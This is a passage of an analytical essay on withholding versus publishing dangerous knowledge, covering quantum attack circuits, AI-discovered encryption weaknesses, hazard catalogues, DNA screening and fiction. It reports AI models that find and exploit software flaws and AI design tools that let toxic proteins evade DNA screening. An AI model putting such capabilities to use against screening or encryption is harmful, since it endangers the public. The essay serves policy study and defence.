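Google's researchers had previously published such circuits in full. This time they withheld the circuits but published the estimates, because people who think an attack needs a bigger machine may put off preparing for it. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to follow the same approach. They also worried that unsupported estimates could damage a cryptocurrency just by frightening its owners, so the team backed its figures with a zero-knowledge proof.

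A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Alice has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Bob, who is colour-blind. Bob hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough rounds, Bob is convinced that the colours differ, but he never learns which ball is red.

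In Google's version, the team ran its secret circuit through a public program that counted the circuit's qubits and gates and tested whether it added points correctly on 9,024 random inputs. The program generated these inputs from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. Other software then produced a short proof that the program had run on some secret circuit and accepted it. A circuit that was wrong on 1 per cent of inputs would have almost no chance of passing. One that was wrong on 1 input in 1,000 would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, but this hardly matters, because Shor's algorithm needs correct answers only for most inputs.

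The proof covered a single point addition. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the limit was 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A full attack needs 28 additions, each with about 200,000 more gates for table lookups. The total is about 81 million gates, which is within the published 90 million. The proof did not cover the estimates of physical qubits or running time, which depend on assumptions about future hardware.

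The team acknowledged that the proof revealed two features of its method, but considered both unsurprising because recent work on the problem already shared them. The proof also revealed how small a circuit could be, which gave other researchers a target.

### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

About two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof for a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's, with a reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit could not run on a quantum computer, but Google's original verification software accepted the proof. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found errors in the checking program that let some operations run without being counted and let others erase information, which quantum operations of this kind cannot do.

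The errors did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version on 15 April. But anyone who had accepted the first proof had trusted the program as well as the mathematics. Ryan could find the errors only because Google had published the program and good instructions for using it. If the team had kept those secret too, nobody outside it could have checked the proof properly.

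The circuits did not stay secret for long either. On 1 June, Craig Gidney, one of the Google team, announced in a blog post, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), that a French researcher had matched them. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design that used about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) described a design with only 835 qubits, though it needed about 24 times as many gates as Google's smaller circuit.

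In an open contest, more than 100 people working with AI agents tried to minimize the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July, *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) had reported a score of about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. The contest's task was slightly easier than the one a full attack requires, but a version of the solution adapted to the full attack scored about 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's figure.

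Gidney had expected the secret to last less than a year. Four months before the announcement, his team had published the main technique in a paper on a different algorithm. No outsider is known to have connected that paper with elliptic curves before the announcement, but Schrottenloher did so within two months afterward, which suggests that the announcement helped. If the average wait were two months, a secret like this would have about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting a year after its announcement.

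Gidney gave three reasons to expect other such proofs to fail. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing it might increase the number working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A violent adversary also learns from the announcement whom to coerce. He concluded that researchers "should just publish openly", although the paper he had co-written two months earlier called it prudent to stop publishing such details.

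Gidney's argument is persuasive in this case. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run the circuits, and two months is far too short for banks or cryptocurrencies to replace their encryption. The estimates gave them a reason to hurry, and they would have had the same reason if Google had also published the circuits. His argument is weaker when the information needed to work out a secret has not already been published.

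### Restricting access to an AI model

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. At launch the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities without human help, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The organisations could report each flaw they found through ordinary coordinated disclosure. Everyone else knew that such a model existed but could not use it.

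On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, though it is unclear how much they gained from it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

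Giving selected defenders a head start also leaves out most other defenders. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). A few days later, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). By then, one company could no longer keep such capabilities scarce by limiting access to its own model.

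Anthropic was more open about attacks that did not affect systems in use. In July it published details of two that Mythos had helped to find, one on HAWK (a proposed post-quantum signature method) and one on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was only a modest speed-up, so checking it required careful proofs.

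### The December 2026 announcement

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in encryption in current use, without offering public proof. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. It described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat" (NSA, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

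*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible, since a weakness that nobody can exploit widely today may later expose messages that adversaries are recording now, but readers had to work this out themselves. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call to move faster, and that the NSA did not name the affected systems.

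Soghoian wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST waited until late on 3 December to comment and named no algorithms either. He understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to piece the story together from "breadcrumbs". Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

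On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

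The White House shared the statement, and an American official told reporters that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This is the closest thing to outside verification so far, but the public has to trust the agency's word.

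Investors reacted without knowing which systems were affected. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. On 5 December bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the companies' reassurance, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Rumours about AI and encryption were circulating before the warnings, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the announcements caused. Still, this was the kind of harm Google's team had tried to prevent by publishing a proof.

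Anthropic and OpenAI might have found it harder to provide proof. People who find a fast attack can show that they have a method, without revealing it, by solving a challenge set by outsiders. They cannot do this if the attack would still take an impractical amount of computing.

### What withholding bought

| Case | What people withheld | For how long | What defenders did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
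| Mousepox | Nothing | No delay | Work on drugs followed publication |
| Bird flu | Methods and mutations | Four to six months | Officials drew up rules for vetting experiments |
| Botulinum toxin | Genetic sequence | Correction in print in 2016 | Fewer laboratories could work on a treatment |
| Google's circuits | The circuit designs | About two months until others matched them | Too little time to replace encryption |
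| Claude Mythos Preview | General access to the model | About two months until a similar release | Selected organisations worked on their own software |
| December 2026 weaknesses | Algorithms, methods and dates | Still withheld | Companies and agencies sped up their migration |

The December announcement has produced the clearest defensive action, because defenders can respond without knowing which weakness the models found, whereas bird flu surveillance depended on knowing the mutations. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. The NSA asked organisations to list where they use vulnerable cryptography, buy equipment that supports the new standards, and plan to replace hardware they cannot update.

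Even so, the announcement revealed a good deal. Attackers learned that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they need not look for programming errors. They also learned that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, which suggests looking at the older methods those standards replace. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times then reported that the findings do not break RSA keys of the common 617-digit size. This reassured banks but also ruled out another target for attackers. If an attacker has 12 equally likely places to look and public reassurances rule out 8 of them, the average search falls from 6.5 tries to 2.5.

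Other clues may mislead an attacker. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods it does not approve for government use, including some that websites widely use. An attacker might take this as a list of the broken methods, but the agency could have wanted them removed for other reasons.

The most useful clue is probably that two companies found weaknesses independently within a short period. This suggests that a third developer with a comparable model could do the same, and the companies noted that laboratories outside America are also doing such research. If the estimate that Chinese models are 90 days behind is right, a rival might reach the same point by early March 2027, or sooner if the discoveries were several months old when the companies announced them. Many organisations will still be using the old methods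 then, since even the American federal deadline for key agreement is the end of 2030.

An embargo that lasted until most users had migrated could therefore run for four years or more. Writing about Google's proof, Trail of Bits argued that proving a flaw exists is no substitute for eventually publishing the details. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a publication date. They also withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long the details have already been kept secret.

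## Can the full list be confined to trusted assessors?

A small group can probably keep a full hazard catalogue secret for some years. But the group will struggle to notice its own mistakes, and other countries may suspect it of designing weapons. Several existing systems restrict part of such a list. The most promising ones let people act on an entry without reading it.

### How a restricted catalogue could work

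Suppose a government sets up a catalogue of 100 entries and clears 20 assessors to work on it. Any scientist may submit an entry, but only assessors may read the entries. A biologist who notices a danger can then submit it to the catalogue instead of a journal, or instead of starting a chain of private conversations like the one that preceded the mirror bacteria warning. An assessor judges whether the danger is real, how soon someone could create it, and what defenders could do.

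The government also has to decide how many assessors see each entry. Compartmentalization means dividing secret knowledge so that each person sees only the part they need for their job. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each assessor has a 1 per cent chance each year of leaking everything they know, and a 50 per cent chance of spotting a serious mistake in an entry they read.

| Assessors who see each entry | Chance that a given entry leaks within ten years | Chance that all of them miss a serious mistake |
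|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 26 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 20 | 87 per cent | about 1 in a million |

One leaker gives away 15 entries if each entry has three readers, and the whole catalogue if all 20 assessors see everything. The last column is too optimistic, because assessors with similar training tend to miss the same mistakes.

Compartmentalization also makes entries harder to compare, and planners want a catalogue mainly to compare them. Assessors could score their entries on a common scale and send the planner only code numbers and scores. The planner would then know that entry 14 is the worst without knowing what to buy in response.

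Somebody therefore has to turn entry 14 into an instruction that others can follow without knowing the reason. A health ministry can tell hospitals to fit air filters, and a funder can ask its staff to refer certain grant applications to a special panel. The reason is harder to guess if the instruction is broad, but broad instructions cost more to carry out. People who never learn the reason also can't tell when an instruction has become obsolete, and after a few uneventful years they may stop following it.

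### Public control lists

Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms when they need people to obey rules about them. A laboratory cannot follow a rule about a pathogen if it is not allowed to know the name. The American select agent list names pathogens and toxins that laboratories need permission to hold. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, publishes a similar list for exporters. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, a 2004 article in Arms Control Today, reports that more than 300 facilities and 11,000 people had permission to work with select agents by June of that year. No government could expect that many people to keep a list secret.

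These lists give attackers little help because they mostly name well-known diseases and toxins. That also makes them poor guides to the future, since a list of known organisms leaves out any that nobody has made yet. Lewis and colleagues noted in 2018 that American rules on risky research covered only certain experiments on certain select agents, and that it was easy to imagine dangerous work the rules didn't cover.

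The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted possible biological weapons into three categories in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) cites this as an early example of an approach that emphasizes worst cases, usually with little regard for what real adversaries can do or want. Compilers could correct this by using intelligence reports, but would then usually have to classify the result.

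### A secret ranking and its mistakes

In April 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide what to spend on defences. Battelle, a research contractor, produced the first assessment in nine months, and the department sent it to the White House on 31 January 2006, according to CISSM's *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC*. The assessment was classified SECRET and ranked 28 agents, one of them genetically engineered.

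The department then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. In its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the council identified mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results". Five of the reviewers described a more basic fault in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). The assessment assigned probabilities to a terrorist's choices as if they were natural events like earthquakes, although a terrorist looks for the option that does the most harm.

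For example, suppose a terrorist can combine any of 10 pathogens with any of 10 targets. One of the 100 combinations would kill 100,000 people and each of the others would kill 100. An analyst who treats all the combinations as equally likely expects about 1,100 deaths from an attack. But a terrorist who knows which combination is worst will choose it and kill 100,000.

The reviewers unanimously judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk. They also objected that its intended users could not see its assumptions or try alternatives. The department received a draft of the review for security checks in January 2008 and expected the final version to be released on 26 September, more than two and a half years after the assessment reached the White House (DHS, 2008). By then the department had completed a second assessment, and Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in it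 would have altered their criticisms.

This case shows that cleared experts can make serious errors and then build on them, and that outsiders can correct a secret document if its owner gives them access, although here that took a long time. The mathematical mistakes did not depend on any secret about a pathogen, so the department could probably have published the method for anyone to check and kept the data classified.

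An assessor that earns money from studying threats also has a reason to rate them highly. In December 2006 Battelle won the contract to run the government's new laboratory for studying biological threats, though nobody has shown that the prospect of winning it influenced Battelle's ranking.

### Screening orders against a hidden list

SecureDNA, a free service run by a Swiss foundation, checks DNA orders against a list of hazards that its users cannot read. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service also keeps customers' orders private.

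The company's software cuts each order into short pieces and turns each piece into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The database contains only the codes of dangerous pieces, so it can find matches without holding the pieces themselves. But the pieces are so short that someone with the coding method could encode every possible piece and look up the results. SecureDNA therefore makes the coding depend on a secret key, which separate computers called keyservers apply.

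The order must also be hidden from the keyservers, so the software disguises each piece before sending it. Suppose a piece is the number 5 and the software multiplies it by 3. The keyserver receives only 15, multiplies it by its secret key, 7, and sends back 105. The software divides by 3 and gets 35, the code for the piece. In this toy version the company could find the key by dividing 35 by 5, so the real system uses an operation that nobody can feasibly undo. SecureDNA also splits the key among several keyservers, so a thief would have to break into more than one. The keyservers also limit how many pieces anyone can check.

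When Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA from American, European and Chinese suppliers, every sequence it refused was closely related to a listed hazard. They estimated that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide.

They also wrote that "by design, no one" would know the complete readable list. A scientist who spotted a new threat could add it without the operators, and perhaps the other contributors, seeing it. This is the nearest existing model for a catalogue that people can use but not read. However, every entry at the time was already public, so the test did not show how well the system would protect a real secret.

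*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a curator holds the readable list. SecureDNA's team told the researchers that secrecy mattered mainly for the relatively few new hazards that are not yet widely known. The researchers also found a security weakness and reported it to the team, which fixed it in version 1.1.0.

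Even perfect cryptography would not hide everything, because a customer whose apparently harmless order is refused without explanation learns that somebody considers the sequence dangerous. The US Energy Department had the same problem when it classified private letters about the hydrogen bomb.

Secret entries also complicate exemptions. SecureDNA's foundation certifies national biosafety authorities, which certify local officers, who approve laboratories to order particular hazards. An officer who received a request involving a secret hazard would have to either approve it blindly or learn the secret. The method also requires an exact item to match, such as a DNA sequence, so it can't screen for a general idea such as mirror bacteria.

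### Tiered access to biological data

In 2012 nobody had a system for sharing the details of the bird flu experiments only with the people who needed them, but a small system of this kind now exists. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a confidential project that began in late 2023, after researchers found that AI design tools could alter toxic proteins so that DNA screening missed them. The researchers spent ten months working with partners to improve the screening, and published the study in Science in October 2025, after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements.

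The researchers left the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation. Anyone who wants them must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms. The material is divided into tiers by hazard. Microsoft gave an endowment to fund the arrangement, which includes rules for passing the material to another organisation if IBBIS closes and for releasing it when the danger subsides. The rules on release could prevent a repeat of the secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles, which outlived its purpose. But the archive covers only one study, so it is a modest test of whether such a system could handle a whole field.

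*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger scheme, mainly to keep the most dangerous new data out of AI training. The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The controls get stricter up to level 4, which covers data on changes that could make a likely pandemic virus worse. At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Researchers in England already analyse health records this way.

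Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, because the US National Institutes of Health both funds research and oversees it. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone could appeal. The rules would cover only new data, from private companies as well as government grantees. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a Science article by an overlapping group, cites support from more than 100 researchers for preventing harmful uses of biological AI.

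Other proposals have different priorities. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, wants the American government to build a shared access system that also makes ordinary data easier to use. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, would let many scientists use riskier AI tools through an online service, where the developer can monitor their use, without giving them the whole model. They warn that tests of users' legitimacy must not exclude responsible researchers in unusual circumstances.

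Checking every user could delay access when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials would first have to recognize the outbreak, and they may need early data to do so.

Most of this has not been put into practice. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how AI models should respond to dangerous biology questions, notes that nobody has systematically deployed identity checks for AI biosecurity, although neighbouring fields use them. Yassif, of NTI, is unsure whether controls on human pathogen data alone would be enough. The levels also create an attention hazard, because anyone can learn from a public description of level 4 which kinds of data experts fear most.

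### Spies and insiders

A complete catalogue would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, which could steal in one operation what would otherwise take it years to compile. The service would also learn which threats the owner had missed.

Tucker thought that trusted insiders posed the greatest risk of leaks, and that background checks could reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both spied for Moscow for years. The anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 appear to have contained material from an American biodefence laboratory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

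Those letters involved stolen or misused material, which a catalogue does not supply. But the people best qualified to judge an entry are often the ones best able to carry it out. A disaffected assessor might need only a laboratory to use the list, whereas a terrorist group that obtained it would usually lack the skill. Giving each assessor only a few entries, all outside their own laboratory skills, would reduce this danger but make the assessments worse.

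### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

A written catalogue breaks no treaty, but assessors who cannot tell whether an entry is realistic will be tempted to test it. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret American projects that did such testing.

| Project | Agency | What it involved |
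|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | A model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse, tested with harmless substitutes |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small germ factory in Nevada, built from commercial parts and tested with harmless substitutes |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan, not yet carried out, to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described and test the American vaccine against it |

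The Biological Weapons Convention permits protective research on germs but bans equipment designed to deliver them in war. Some officials thought Clear Vision broke this ban, and one of them said at the time that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". Government lawyers decided that it was legal because its purpose was defensive.

Secrecy had also weakened supervision inside the government. Former officials said the White House did not know the full scope of the work and that the Pentagon had not told it about the factory. The CIA said it had briefed White House staff and congressional committees on its own projects.

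The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations under the treaty. Weeks before the article appeared, the government had also rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to disclose certain defensive research sites and accept inspections. Many national security officials had argued that this would give adversaries a "road map" to America's most serious vulnerabilities. According to Miller and colleagues, officials said secrecy was a significant reason for the rejection. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman denied this.

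Foreign governments said little in public, but one European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for others to pass off questionable work as biodefence. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, wrote that American allies were angry but hid it out of sympathy after the attacks of 11 September. So the muted reaction is weak evidence that the projects did no diplomatic damage. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely by undermining the norm against them. That is plausible but hard to test, because governments that start weapons programmes rarely explain why.

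Tucker and Rosenberg wanted the United States to declare such projects but keep sensitive details secret. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, went further and said such experiments should be done openly. Declaring a project would reveal which threat worried the government, but the three projects leaked anyway, and the secrecy made them look worse.

### Would an international registry help?

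An international registry would hold entries from many countries and let assessors from all of them judge the dangers together. This would have some advantages. A DNA screening list protects people only if suppliers everywhere use it, and they are more likely to accept one that no single government controls. Baum and colleagues, who included Chinese, American, Danish and Israeli scientists, took no government money for this reason. Assessors from several countries might also be less prone to what Tucker calls mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary would approach a problem as the analyst would. And countries that assess threats together have less reason to suspect one another.

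The main objection is that some members might want the weapons, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Each entry would also reveal what the government submitting it knew or feared, so governments would probably submit only what everyone already knew. More readers would also make a leak more likely. If ten countries each sent 20 assessors, and all 200 could read everything, the chance of a leak in the earlier example would reach 87 per cent in one year instead of ten.

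| Who has to trust | Whom | To do what | Partial check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists who submit entries | The registry's staff | Keep the entries from spies and weapons programmes | Split each entry among several people |
| Assessors | Contributing governments | Submit real dangers, not decoys | Have another country review each entry |
| Member governments | One another | Not turn entries into weapons | Declare and inspect defensive laboratories |
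| Companies and health departments | Assessors | Have a good reason for unexplained instructions | Allow appeals to an independent panel |
| Countries outside the registry | All the members | Use it only for defence | Publish the registry's rules and projects |

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. Five countries could each hold part of a key, with any three parts needed to unlock the registry. Three countries could still conspire to read the entries, or block everyone else by refusing to cooperate. Requiring four parts would make conspiracy harder, but would let two countries block the rest. These safeguards are strongest when the registry only has to check whether a sequence matches an entry. Human assessors still have to read an entry to judge it, and encryption can't protect what they remember afterward.

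Tucker suggested starting with joint threat assessments among allies, who already share many secrets. This would be easier to arrange than a global registry, but it would do little to reassure Russia or China. Rivals could take part in a shared screening list and a public register of defensive projects from the start, because neither requires a government to reveal its most dangerous ideas.

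## Do novelists and futurists already publish such lists?

Novelists and futurists have described dangerous inventions in public for more than a century, and hardly anyone checks their work for hazards first. A government that confines its own catalogue to 20 assessors has no control over this literature. But novels and essays mostly supply ideas and vivid images, seldom usable data, and nobody has vetted the ideas or ranked them by how well they would work. Keeping the catalogue secret may therefore still be useful, even if an attacker can find the same ideas in a paperback.

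### Wells and Szilard

H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, describes a world war in the 1950s in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. In *Between science and science fiction*, Korenič Tratnik (2026) traces the idea to the chemist Frederick Soddy, to whom Wells dedicated the book. Unlike real atomic bombs, Wells's were made from an invented element that kept exploding for weeks, losing half its power every 17 days.

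Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that it impressed him greatly, but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". A newspaper report in September 1933 set him thinking instead. It described how Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, while crossing a London street.

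Wells had more influence on what Szilard did next. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. It stayed secret until 1949. Szilard said he knew what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells", and fear of the consequences also led him to campaign for fission physicists to withhold their results.

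By Szilard's own account, the novel showed him the consequences but taught him no physics. Seeing those consequences made him secretive and probably keener to start an American bomb programme before Germany had one. The bomb did not depend on the novel's influence, since physicists in several countries saw the possibility within months of the discovery of fission.

Szilard later wrote fiction himself to influence governments. According to Korenič Tratnik, Szilard gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a translated excerpt from *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), his story about how the nuclear arms race might end.

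### Cartmill's "Deadline"

In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship sent a confidential note to about 13,000 newspapers and every radio station, asking them not to mention atomic energy, heavy water, cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator) or any of nine named substances, including uranium. The note was itself a short hazard catalogue with a very large readership. However, the office had overlooked fiction, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017).

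John W. Campbell edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*, which had been printing atomic stories for years. He wrote letters to the writer Cleve Cartmill explaining what he knew about uranium bombs, and Cartmill turned them into "Deadline", a story about an agent sent to destroy such a bomb. The magazine published it in the March 1944 issue, and on 8 March a counter-intelligence officer arrived at Campbell's office. Investigators recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's post and had his letter carrier question him about the story, but they found no leak.

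Berger (1976), in *The Triumph of Prophecy*, thought the story's bomb was close enough to the real one to explain the visits. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, found little truth in the story beyond the fact that a bomb could use uranium-235, which many people had already worked out. An officer at Oak Ridge, where the government was purifying uranium, accepted that the facts might be public but thought that gathering them in one convenient package was a serious breach of security. The government made much the same argument against *The Progressive* 35 years later.

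Officials ordered Campbell to comply with the censorship note. Science fiction fans say he replied that readers were so used to atomic stories that suddenly dropping them would raise suspicion. Bunk's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb* repeats this, and in 1946 the fan magazine *Scientifictionist* reported that he had persuaded the army. But the *New York Review of Science Fiction* found no record of his reply, and no atomic war stories over the next year. Both versions may be partly true, because Campbell kept publishing Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories, which mention atomic power but take place thousands of years in the future.

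Whatever Campbell told the army, the argument was good, and he had evidence for it. In a July 1941 article for a popular magazine, he had noted that American scientists had stopped talking about fission. The following year, Georgy Flerov inferred from the same silence that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb.

Novelists also drew on complaints about secrecy. In August 1941 the New York Times reported that the president of the National Association of Science Writers had protested against censorship of news about uranium-235. A character in *The Last Secret*, a thriller published in early 1944, repeats the protest almost word for word. The censors asked the publisher to be more careful, but it sold the reprint rights twice more before the war ended.

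The government seems to have suppressed only one atomic story, Philip Wylie's "The Paradise Crater", and it learned of that one because a cautious editor sent it to Washington for approval. The War Department objected in July 1945, and the story appeared that autumn, after the war. Editors who didn't ask for approval avoided this problem, and any voluntary review of fiction would likewise miss the stories that editors didn't submit.

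Fiction can also make a real danger look silly. In April 1945, a newspaper comic strip showed Superman facing a cyclotron, and an army officer judged that the strip would make many readers take the machine less seriously. Even Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had at first thought it "a crazy Buck Rogers project", according to Bunk.

### A thriller in the White House

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a lone terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Crowley's *Germs*, a review of a history of biological weapons, reports that a molecular biologist urged President Bill Clinton to read the novel. Clinton then asked his cabinet members what they thought of it. Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* recounts that Clinton also took John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, aside to ask whether such an attack was plausible. In April 1998 Clinton met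 scientists and cabinet members to discuss bioterrorism, and a scholar quoted by Time attributed the meeting to the novel.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) goes further and says that fears dating from Clinton's reading led his administration to make biological defence a top priority. This probably gives Preston too much credit, because Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack had already alarmed Washington and William Cohen had held up his bag of sugar five months before the meeting.

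Still, Clinton could have asked for a secret briefing on germ weapons at any time, and it seems to have taken a thriller to make him do so. Bostrom calls the danger here "evocation hazard", the risk that a vivid presentation triggers harmful states of mind that dry prose would not. In this case the vivid presentation prompted a defender to act, and a ranked table might not have done so.

Preston's novel may also have directed the president's attention to the wrong threat. Critics soon dismissed its virus as implausible. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, had reportedly advised Preston to replace anthrax with a less plausible engineered virus, and to have the terrorist die of it to discourage imitators. If the report is right, this informal hazard review made the book less useful to an attacker, but it also made the warning that the president took seriously less accurate.

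The novel might have influenced al-Qaeda indirectly, by leading American officials to talk more about the threat. Ayman al-Zawahiri cited American warnings about germ weapons in his memo a year after Clinton's meeting, but there is no sign that he had heard of Preston.

### Futurists' lists

Futurists write more openly about danger than novelists do, so their work looks more like a hazard catalogue. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might multiply out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need such machines, and that people who deliberately used it for weapons were the greater concern. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term, but by then it had been in circulation for 18 years, and a correction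 in a technical journal was unlikely to reach most people who had heard it.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, discussed runaway replicators, engineered diseases and intelligent robots together in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired in April 2000. He feared that these technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction, because they would require knowledge but no rare materials or large factories. He wanted humanity to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. To argue for this, he had to tell a large readership which kinds he meant, much as a born-secret law has to name its subject.

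The journalist George Dvorsky published a list called "10 Horrifying Technologies That Should Never Be Allowed To Exist." It includes weaponized pathogens, which already exist, and time travel, which may be impossible. Anders Sandberg discussed the list in a blog post, *Objectively evil technology*, and found that only four of the ten entries were mainly about mass death or extinction. Most of the others concerned suffering or the loss of autonomy, such as virtual prisons and mind-reading devices. While summarizing the entry on nanotechnology, Sandberg added two weapons of his own, which shows how readily such a list leads readers to extend it.

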